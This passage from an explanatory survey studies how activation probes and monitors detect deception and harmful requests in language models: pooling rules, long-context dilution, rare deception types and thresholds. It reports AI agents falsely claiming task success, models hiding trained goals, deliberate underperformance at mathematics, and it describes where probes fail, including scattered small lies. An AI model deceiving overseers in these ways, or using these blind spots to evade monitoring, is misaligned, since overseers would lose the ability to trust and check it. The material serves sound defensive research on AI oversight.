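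A strong average effect doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many vectors pointing in different directions changed behaviour in the same way, so the model may not itself use the direction of a vector that works.

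## Can a probe that averages over tokens miss a short passage?

A steering vector averages over examples, and a probe that monitors conversations often averages over the tokens in each one. The probe scores every token, but a developer needs a single score to decide whether to flag the whole text. If a model tells one lie in a long, otherwise honest answer, the rule for combining token scores (the pooling rule) can determine whether the lie changes the single score enough to notice.

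### Four pooling rules

Let s_j be the score of token j in a text of n tokens. For a linear probe, s_j is a weighted sum of the activations at that token. Four common rules turn these scores into one:

- Mean pooling: (1/n) Σ s_j
- Maximum pooling: max_j s_j
- Attention-weighted pooling: Σ exp(a_j) s_j / Σ exp(a_j), where a_j is a second learned score that sets how much token j counts
- Maximum of rolling means: max_i (1/T)(s_i + … + s_{i+T−1}), the highest average over any T neighbouring tokens

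Suppose a ten-token text has the scores −1, −1, −1, 3, 4, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1, where a positive score suggests deception. Let a_j be 2 for tokens with positive scores and 0 for the others, so that each positive token counts about 7.4 times as much as each of the others. The rolling window covers three tokens. The table also gives results for the same three positive tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens, and for a harmless text of 1,000 tokens in which one token scores 4 by chance. All the remaining tokens in both longer texts score −1.

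| Pooling rule | Passage in 10 tokens | Passage in 1,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.988 | −0.995 |
| Attention-weighted | 2.04 | −0.913 | −0.963 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of zero, all four rules flag the short text, but the mean and the attention-weighted average miss the same passage in the long text. The maximum finds the passage in both texts but can't distinguish it from the stray token. The rolling mean can distinguish them with any threshold between 0.67 and 3.

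Attention could avoid this dilution by giving the suspicious tokens a high enough a_j. For three tokens to carry half of the total weight, their a_j must be higher than the other tokens' by 5.8 in a text of 1,000 tokens and by 12.7 in a text of a million. A probe trained only on short texts can do well in training without learning such a large gap.

### Attack requests in very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) measures this effect on real activations. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users' requests for help with cyber-attacks. These probes don't detect deception by the model, but the study is relevant because it tests what happens when a short passage sits inside a very long text.

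Most of the training examples were short. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long ones, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories. They made long harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on a validation set containing only short prompts. They used the same set to choose each probe's threshold, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks.

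| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Trained with attention, scored by maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling windows with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

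The mean-pooled linear probe missed almost every long attack. The percentages in that column are mostly consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, which would mean this probe caught two. One probe based on maximums missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe in the last row for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

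An attention probe can also handle long prompts if its training data includes them. Adding them cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training took 22 times the resources, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

The training set-up may have made the linear probe's result somewhat worse. On public datasets, a linear probe trained the same way had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. The researchers attribute this gap to having tuned the set-up for larger probes. But the attention probe, which the set-up did suit, also missed most of the long attacks, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the main reason the linear probe missed them.

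### Lost information or the wrong threshold?

A threshold that suits short texts can fail on long ones even if the pooled score still separates harmful texts from harmless ones. The developer can then choose a new threshold for long texts. But no threshold will help if pooling has removed the difference between the two groups.

Much of the maximum's problem comes from using the same threshold for longer texts. With independent noise, the earlier threshold of 4.26 standard deviations flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, 9.6% of harmless 10,000-token texts, and almost every harmless million-token text. Raising the threshold to 5.61 lowers the rate for million-token texts to 1%.

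The Gemini results fit this explanation. Kramár and colleagues repeated their analysis with missed attacks counting one-fifth as much, which favours higher thresholds. The maximum-scored probe then flagged 3.82% of harmless long prompts instead of 43.97%, and still missed only 2.16% of long attacks. However, the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.35% to 24.13%, because the same threshold applied to both lengths. The new weighting may also have selected a different random seed, so the threshold may not explain the whole change.

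Under the weighting that favours higher thresholds, the mean-pooled probe flagged no long prompts, whether harmless or attacks. Under the original weighting, it flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts and 0.87% of the long attacks. These rates are close, as they would be for a detector with no information, though both are based on a handful of prompts. The study doesn't report an AUROC for long prompts alone, which would show whether a much lower threshold could have separated the two groups.

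A rough calculation suggests that a probe that averages over tokens can miss a short passage. Suppose a harmful request takes up 300 of 900,000 tokens, and each of its tokens scores 10 points higher than the surrounding code. The request then raises the mean by 0.0033. If the average score varies from one codebase to another with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC is about 0.51, barely better than chance. This estimate would be too low if a request near the start of the prompt also changed the activations of the code after it.

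The token scores contained the missing information. The second probe in the table uses the same kind of linear score as the first, but takes a moving average of the scores along the text and keeps the highest value. This change in pooling reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%.

### When length only changes the scale

In some settings, averaging loses only scale. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana used probes to judge whether claims were true in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). They gave a model each claim twice, once followed by "Is this claim true? Yes" and once by "Is this claim true? No", and trained the probe on the difference between the two sets of activations.

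The two prompts are identical up to the last token, and activations never depend on later tokens, so the activations are identical up to that point as well. Averaging over all L tokens and subtracting therefore gives

mean(Yes) − mean(No) = (h_Yes − h_No)/L

where h_Yes and h_No are the activations at the last token. Mean pooling produces the same vector as the last token alone, divided by the length of the prompt. The researchers confirmed this on stored activations, where the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99999.

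Prompts had a median of 17 to 20 tokens in a dataset of simple facts and about 195 in a dataset of film reviews. Averaging therefore gave the same evidence about a tenth as much weight in the reviews, but a probe trained on short claims still used the decision boundary it had learned from them. Multiplying the mean by the prompt length, L, would correct this completely. It would not fix the mean in the Gemini study, where the other 900,000 tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so their contributions don't cancel.

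Using the last token instead of the mean over tokens had moderate effects in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. AUROC rose by 0.022 for probes based on the difference between class means and didn't change for logistic regression. The rate at which the probes of two different models both accepted the same false claim fell from 11.0% to 9.1% for difference-of-means probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% for logistic regression. For difference-of-means probes, this rate fell by nine percentage points on one dataset with long claims but by less than one point on the simple facts.

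Longer texts can also weaken detection even when a method doesn't pool token scores. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guardrail models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler lengthened the texts from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe texts detected fell from 76% to 25%. When the texts repeated the unsafe passage instead, the share fell only from about 85% to about 68%. Dilution therefore caused most of the loss, but length itself also had some effect.

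A more capable model may avoid much of this. Kramár and colleagues also prompted language models to classify the requests directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones.

### When averaging works better

Some properties are spread over many tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice in an emergency. They compared six pooling rules: the four above (with a rolling window of 40 tokens), the last token's score, and a "softmax" average that gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens.

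Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best on data unlike the training set, with small differences between them. Using only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the maximum, or the maximum of rolling means, came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to reveal the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that rules that use every token did better on the other datasets because a reader often needs the whole conversation to judge how much is at stake.

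The texts in this study had at most about 4,000 tokens, so a short passage was averaged with far fewer other tokens than in the Gemini study. Even so, the researchers found that a harmless context could lower the score of a harmful request. One example asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street.

An attention probe can also weight the wrong tokens. In another example, the word "jammer" scored high for stakes, but the probe gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. Taking the maximum token score would have kept the high score for "jammer". But it would also keep the high score for "emergency" in a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, which the attention probe already misclassified.

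Factual errors may be more localized in a text than signs of high stakes are. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the mean and the maximum for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The maximum did better in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. The gain was small compared with the Gemini results, but the test used answers to questions instead of prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

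### What deception probes have pooled

Early probes for strategic deception scored every token of a response and averaged the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The training data were pairs of identical true statements, one following a system prompt to be honest and the other following a system prompt to be deceptive. Logistic regression worked best at separating deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception, and it reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, a set of 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

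That is a strong result, but it doesn't show whether the probe can detect a short lie in a long answer. In one Roleplaying example, a student who missed a deadline through poor time management falsely claims that their grandmother needed urgent surgery. The lie fills most of the reply, so averaging over tokens dilutes its signal very little.

Bajwa and Poesio repeated the experiment on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and compared three pooling rules. They also tested probes for high stakes and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic-regression probes on data unlike the training set.

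| Test | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answer in two contexts | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The mean did best on Roleplaying, but its AUROC was far below 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this gap to the smaller model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this probe caught only 7.8% of the deceptive Roleplaying answers.

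Sycophancy was the exception because of how the replies were written. In "I think 18 − 12 = 5", only the last number differs from the honest reply, so the mean combines one informative token with about ten uninformative ones. In one example, the attention probe gave 38% of its weight to the informative token. So dilution can matter even in a reply of a dozen tokens. Bajwa and Poesio didn't test taking the maximum over tokens.

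They also plotted the deception score of every token for one pair of identical statements, one under an honest system prompt and one under a deceptive prompt. Because the words are the same, any difference in the scores comes from the context. Such a plot can show whether a high average comes from a few tokens or from all of them. But a single pair from the same source as the training data can't establish which pattern is usual. The deceptive instruction also applied to the whole statement, not to a short passage within it.

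The choice of tokens may matter little when responses are short. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on statements of fact, varying which response tokens the probes used, such as the first five or all but the last ten. This choice explained 0.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%, so a developer working with short responses would gain more by improving those instructions.

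AI agents produce much longer records, and a lie may take up only one sentence of them. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks that averaged 16 turns. In one task, the agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. To monitor such runs, the researchers replay them through an open-weight model, score every token the agent wrote, and take the highest as the score for the whole run. This keeps 15 honest turns from diluting one false report, but the threshold has to allow for the length of the run.

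### Averaging locally, then taking the maximum

The maximum of rolling means averages out some of the noise without diluting a short passage across the whole text. Suppose a text has a million tokens with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and ten neighbouring tokens carry an extra shift of 2. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the mean and the maximum each flag this text only about 1% of the time. The maximum of ten-token rolling means flags it at least 76% of the time. Averaging ten tokens cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.32, so the expected mean of the window covering the passage is 6.3 standard deviations above zero.

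The window has to roughly match the length of the passage. With a window of 40 tokens, the detection rate in this example falls to about 5%, because 30 ordinary tokens dilute the ten in the passage. A developer who doesn't know the length can use several windows at once. Splitting the 1% allowance equally among seven lengths, from one token to the whole text, raises each threshold to at most 5.94 standard deviations. The ten-token window alone still detects the passage about 65% of the time.

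Scattered signals are harder to find. If the same ten tokens lie far apart, each window contains at most one of them, and the detection rate falls back to about 1%. An agent that misleads slightly, by changing one word in each of many reports, could produce this pattern.

A short rolling mean can also easily miss a weak signal spread over the whole text. With the earlier shift of 0.15 on every token, a ten-token rolling mean would flag a million-token text at most 14% of the time, although the plain mean would detect it easily. Adding a window that covers the whole text solves this, provided the average scores of harmless texts don't vary by a similar amount.

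No pooling rule can recover a signal that the token scores don't contain. The rolling-window probe for Gemini missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Some of these misses may come from the window, and others from training data with few similar examples.

Deception by omission could be even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues count it as concealment when an agent knows an important fact but leaves it out of a report that seems complete. Such a report may contain no false sentence for a window to cover, so a probe could detect the concealment only if the activations at the words the agent did write differed from those in an honest report.

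## Can a single probe catch rare kinds of deception?

Training a probe can hide a rare kind of lie among many texts, much as pooling can hide a short lie within one text. Researchers fit the probe to many examples of deception at once, and some kinds are much more common than others. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort the deceptive reports of nine AI agents. Of the 414 cases it could classify, 343 were falsification (an explicit false claim), 69 were concealment, and only two were equivocation (evasive wording about a problem the agent knew of).

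### How common kinds shape the probe

Suppose the activations for honest answers scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A false claim shifts them by 4 in one direction, and an omission shifts them by 4 in a perpendicular direction. A difference-of-means probe scores new answers along the average deceptive shift. If 95% of the deceptive training examples are false claims and the rest are omissions, that average points almost entirely in the false-claim direction, like the steering vector averaged over a 95/5 mix. A false claim then raises the score by 3.99, while an omission raises it by 0.21. The table compares this probe with two alternatives at a 1% false-positive rate and gives the AUROC on test data with the same 95/5 mix.

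| Probe | False claims caught | Omissions caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the 95/5 mixture | 95% | 2% | 0.976 |
| Fitted to equal numbers of each | 69% | 69% | 0.977 |
| One probe for each kind, either can raise the alarm | 92% | 92% | 0.996 |

The first two probes have almost the same AUROC, although one of them misses nearly every omission. Logistic regression gives more weight to examples it still gets wrong, so it would probably catch more omissions than the difference of means. But it minimizes the average loss over all examples, and a rare kind of deception has little influence on that average.

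Separate probes work best here, but someone has to know the kinds of deception in advance and label examples of each. Each extra probe also leaves less of the 1% false-alarm allowance for the others. With 16 kinds at right angles to one another and one probe for each, every threshold rises to 3.23 and the share of deception caught falls to about 78%.

### Sixteen types and 2,000 probes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, published in February 2026, tested matched probes on real activations from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained each probe on identical statements that follow an honest or a deceptive instruction, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. After finding from 2,000 trial probes that the instructions mattered most, they wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception.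 For "counterfeit", for example, the deceptive instruction is to make up sources, and the honest one is to cite only real sources.

The probes were tested on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. The standard instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate validation examples, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the standard instructions. Picking the best of the 16 typed probes for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the same baseline.

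Part of the larger gain comes from choosing after seeing the results. One dataset had only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the highest of 16 such scores would probably be too high. Another dataset, in which models lie about well-known facts under pressure, supplied almost a third of the average gain. Its AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, but an AUROC of 0.374 means the standard probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, and reversing its scores would give 0.626.

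The researchers ran two checks on whether a matching probe can be chosen in advance. First, they split each dataset in half, chose the best typed probe on one half and tested it on the other. That probe ranked first again in 45% of trials, against 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. Second, they asked Gemma to produce each type of deception, using different wording from the training instructions. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the three best probes for only 8.

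Matching helps, but the types overlap. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so these six probes detect much the same thing. The counterfeit probe's scores differed from those of all the others, and it greatly outperformed the standard probe on its own type. A developer might need only a few probes to cover the 16 types, which would use less of the false-alarm allowance. Matching doesn't help with kinds of deception that aren't on the list.

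Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even larger gap between general and specific probes. They tested six general probes on Mistral Small 3.1 in four settings, including ones where the model denied knowing a user's gender or a dangerous procedure. The probes' average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, no better than guessing. One of them, which read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", averaged 0.41. A probe trained on the same activations from half of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half. The activations therefore contained the information, but the general probe had learned the wrong direction to detect it.

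More flexible probes only occasionally improved results in that study, while the types of lie in the training data affected them substantially. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that eight earlier truth and deception probes, all linear, differ mainly in their training data.

### A much larger training set

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to build a general probe from much more data. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues released 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each with its own topic or format. Half contain a statement that the model should know is false because something earlier in the transcript contradicts it. The researchers capped each family at 8,000 transcripts, so none makes up more than 5% of the data. The cap limits how much common kinds of deception can dominate the data, which is the problem in the 95/5 example.

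The target is narrower than the 16 types because it covers false statements but not misleading true ones. An omission therefore counts only if the model later says something false about it. The researchers created an occasion for this in 76% of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to an existing conversation.

Training on more data helped the probes transfer to simulated agent tasks, where some agents secretly pursued a goal the user had not set. In all 12 combinations of probe and model, the average AUROC rose when the training set grew from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts, and nine of the gains were clearly above zero. The best probes generally matched or beat language models that read the agents' actions, at much lower cost.

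Adding families without adding transcripts helped much less. With 39,000 training transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised the average by up to 0.049. Variety may have mattered so little because the added question turns many kinds of deception into the same kind, a false answer about the model's own honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

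The two studies are therefore compatible. A linear probe trained on a few hundred short facts misses many types of deception, while a probe that uses far more data and a standard question transfers better. But neither study tested whether a general probe would still detect a type of deception if its training data included only a handful of examples of that type. Even the smallest family in the FAR.AI training data had 1,394 transcripts, about 0.9% of the total.

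### Reading the covariance as well as the mean

FAR.AI's simplest probe fits a separate linear score at each of six layers, using the activation h_ℓ at one token near the end of the transcript:

s_ℓ = w_ℓ · h_ℓ/κ_ℓ + b_ℓ

Here κ_ℓ is a fixed scale, and w_ℓ and b_ℓ are learned. The probe converts each score to a probability and averages the six probabilities. Averaging reduces the influence of errors in any one layer, but this probe reads only one token directly.

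The covariance probe reads every token of the last question and answer. It joins the activations from all six layers and compresses them into 64 numbers per token, g_t. It then computes how these numbers vary together across the n tokens:

C = (1/n) Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is their average. A classifier combines 256 learned features of this matrix with a separate 64-number mean.

The covariance can distinguish texts that have the same mean. Suppose one feature is active when a text mentions a failed action and another when it claims success:

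| Four-token text | Failure feature | Success feature | Means | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features occur together | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Features occur apart | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 |

*Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced this family of probes for models of DNA. A protein may bind to DNA only where a certain sequence and a certain shape occur together, and Goodfire describes mean pooling as simple and stable but unable to detect such combinations. In its small-scale tests, a learned covariance summary explained 52.9% more of the variation in genomic signals than the mean did.

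FAR.AI's version also uses shrinkage. It replaces C with 0.9C plus 0.1 times a matrix that has the average variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, this reduces the covariances from ±0.25 to ±0.225, so the two texts remain easy to tell apart. But the covariance is still an average over tokens, so a combination that occurs on one token in a long answer would barely change it.

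The covariance probe clearly outperformed the layer-averaged linear probe when models changed a known answer to follow a hint, and on agent tasks with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. It did no better when models denied having a hidden goal, where both probes had a median AUROC of 0.90.

### Hidden goals and political falsehoods

For the hidden-goal test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each had learned to pursue a secret goal, such as inventing citations or treating every user as a man, and to deny having it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial could then be a lie from one model and true from another, so the wording alone wasn't enough to identify the lies.

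They retrained the probes on each model's activations using the same 28 families, which contained no examples of these goals. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads across tokens and layers, had a median AUROC of 0.91. A much simpler method had the same median. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares its probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. The probe could detect these lies, but on this test it added little to the model's own answer.

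The probe's performance also depended on context. One model promoted a fictional cloud company only to enterprise customers. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. For another model, which deliberately did badly at mathematics in English, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. A probe that works well in the situation that triggers a rare behaviour may therefore give a low score when an auditor asks about that behaviour in a different situation.

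The political test used 90 questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. The probes for every model except the smallest reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which makes the two groups easier to separate. Even so, probes trained on general falsehoods detected a kind that their training had not specifically targeted.

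### High AUROC and low recall

AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates f from 0 to 1:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ recall(f) df

False-positive rates below 1% account for only one-hundredth of this average. A detector that catches no deception at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of it at higher rates, has an AUROC of 0.99. Despite that excellent score, it would be useless to a developer who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand.

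The hidden-goal results show how far the two measures can diverge. These figures are for FAR.AI's transformer probe:

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Favours animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 | 5% |

The probe has a higher AUROC for self-promotion than for assuming that the user is a woman, but it catches a much smaller share of the lies. Across all eight models, the median recall was 40%.

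A probe that ranks answers well can also miss deception if its threshold is poorly set. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe's threshold to give 5% false positives on their general dataset, then applied it to the political questions. For Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught every deceptive answer, but the layer-averaged linear probe caught only 17%. Neither probe flagged an honest answer, so a lower threshold would have helped the linear probe.

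AgentDecept, the benchmark of everyday agent tasks, gives a similar warning. Zhang and colleagues measured recall at three false-positive rates:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of three probes | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the falsification probe caught only seven of the 37 deceptive runs in the test (18.9%), even though its AUROC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. With so few deceptive runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%.

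The false-positive rates are per harmless turn but recall is per run, and because a run has many turns, more than 1% of harmless runs could have a false alarm. If the AUROC is also per run, that share is at most about 2.6% at the strictest threshold, because a higher share with such low recall would put the AUROC below 0.979.

The combined detector raises an alarm if the probe for falsification, concealment or equivocation exceeds its threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 29 of 39 deceptive runs, while the falsification probe alone caught all 37 of the deceptive runs it was tested on. Adding probes for rare kinds seems to have lost more detections of the common kind than it gained overall, as can happen when several probes must together stay under one false-positive limit. Zhang and colleagues had so few real examples of concealment and equivocation that they added synthetic ones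 for training, and the two extra test runs are too few to show how well those probes work.

### One case in 10,000

The rarer the deception, the lower the false-positive rate has to be. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among a million conversations, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations, or 0.9%, are deceptive.

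For half of the alarms to be true at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 honest conversations. The 295 harmless runs in the falsification test are far too few to measure a rate that low, because even zero false alarms among them would be consistent with a much higher rate.

Even if only 0.9% of a probe's alarms are true, it can still be useful as a filter. It narrows a million conversations to about 10,000, and deception is 89 times as common in those as in the full set. If a separate check with the same recall and false-positive rate is then run on the flagged conversations, about 81 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms are true. This works only if the two methods make different mistakes. The standard probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, and a check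 that did the same would remove few of those false alarms.

### When noise hides the rare case

These low false-positive rates are a strong argument against the worry that reducing variance hides rare signals. Noise in the scores of honest conversations raises the alarm threshold, which can end up above the typical score of a deceptive conversation.

Suppose that honest conversations have an average score of 0, deceptive ones have an average of 3, and both have normal noise. The developer wants a false-positive rate of 0.009%, which puts the threshold 3.75 standard deviations above zero. For a million conversations with 100 deceptive ones, the results are:

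| | Noise of 1 | Noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 3.75 | 1.87 |
| Deceptive conversations caught | 23 | 99 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 |
| AUROC | 0.983 | above 0.999 |

Halving the noise raises AUROC by less than 0.02 but more than quadruples the number of deceptive conversations caught. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same change would raise recall only from 75% to nearly 100%. Removing noise therefore helps most at the strict thresholds that rare deception requires.

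Repeated readings won't remove much of this noise, because a large part comes from differences in topic and style between conversations. FAR.AI's probes reduce it by scoring each conversation twice, once with "Yes" answering the added question and once with "No". If the two scores are c + d and c − d, where c depends on the topic and d on whether the answer is a lie, subtracting the second from the first leaves 2d. With the added question and this subtraction, every probe did better on the political questions for the larger Qwen models, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

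The threshold also has to suit the conversations that the probe will monitor. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier FAR.AI paper, used lie detectors to decide which responses needed expert review during training. It found that false-positive rates could rise to impractical levels when the detector's training data didn't match the data it later scored.

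Reducing noise can't add a direction that the probe never learned. In the earlier example, at a false-positive rate of 1%, halving the noise raises the share of omissions that the 95/5 probe catches from 1.7% to only 2.8%. With the same reduction, the probe fitted to equal numbers of false claims and omissions catches more than 99% of each.

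## How can a rare signal be told from noise?

An analyst can't tell from one unusual reading whether a rare computation or a measurement error produced it. Seven checks can help, though each misses some cases that another may catch.

### Repeat the measurement on the same input

Suppose an analyst takes r readings of every input. The variance within inputs, W, is the average of each input's own sample variance. The variance between inputs is

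B = Var(input means) − W/r

The analyst subtracts W/r because noise also spreads out the means. In this example, two methods each take three readings of four prompts:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Prompt 3 | −2, −1, 0 | −2, −1, 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 0, 0, 24 |
| Variance within inputs (W) | 1 | 48.75 |
| Variance between inputs (B) | 16.3 | 0.4 |

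Both methods give prompt 4 a mean of 8. With method 1, 94% of the total variance lies between inputs, so prompt 4 really differs from the others. With method 2, less than 1% of the variance lies between inputs, and prompt 4's high mean comes from a single reading.

The split averages over inputs, so it can still hide a very rare case. If an internal quantity is 10 in one conversation out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest, B is only 0.01. With a noise variance of 25, B is 0.04% of the total variance. An analyst should therefore look at the inputs with the highest means one by one, whatever the split.

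Repeating a measurement also can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as most of the error in edge attribution patching. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that even an arbitrary formula would pass a repeatability test if it always gave the same result. To find such an error, the analyst has to compare some readings with an exact calculation or a known answer.

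Variation between runs on the same input can be real behaviour rather than measurement noise, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

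A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and rare mistakes add up over so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. But it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so judge errors probably don't explain most of Llama's result. An analyst can isolate measurement noise by repeating the measurement on a fixed text, but finding rare behaviour requires generating new answers.

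### Choose extremes on one half and check them on the other

Suppose the analyst reads each of the 10,000 conversations once, with a noise standard deviation of 5, and keeps those that score at least 10. About 228 harmless conversations pass. Their scores average 11.9 only because the analyst kept the high ones. On a second reading, their average falls to 0, and only about five of them reach 10 again. The deceptive conversation has an expected score of 10 on both readings.

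To check a rare signal, the analyst has to split the readings rather than the conversations. If a dataset contains only one deceptive conversation, splitting by conversation puts it in one half, so a check on the other half will always fail. If there are two such conversations, a random split puts one in each half 50% of the time, and with five, both halves get at least one about 94% of the time.

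Splitting random seeds into discovery and confirmation groups can also lose a rare result. Suppose a fifth of SAE training runs learn a certain feature. With five runs in each group, the feature has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in any one group. Requiring it to appear in both would reject it in 55% of experiments. A feature found in the discovery runs can instead be tested on new text, without requiring another run to learn it.

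In the Gemini probe study, Kramár and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can change a result. For each type of probe, they compared the test error of the seed that did best on validation data with that of the median seed. Choosing the best validation seed lowered the test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Another seed often did much better on the test data, but choosing it for that reason would have overstated the probe's performance. Switching from a mean-pooled linear probe to the best probe design lowered the error by 0.039, so the design mattered far more than the seed.

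### Plant a rare behaviour and try to recover it

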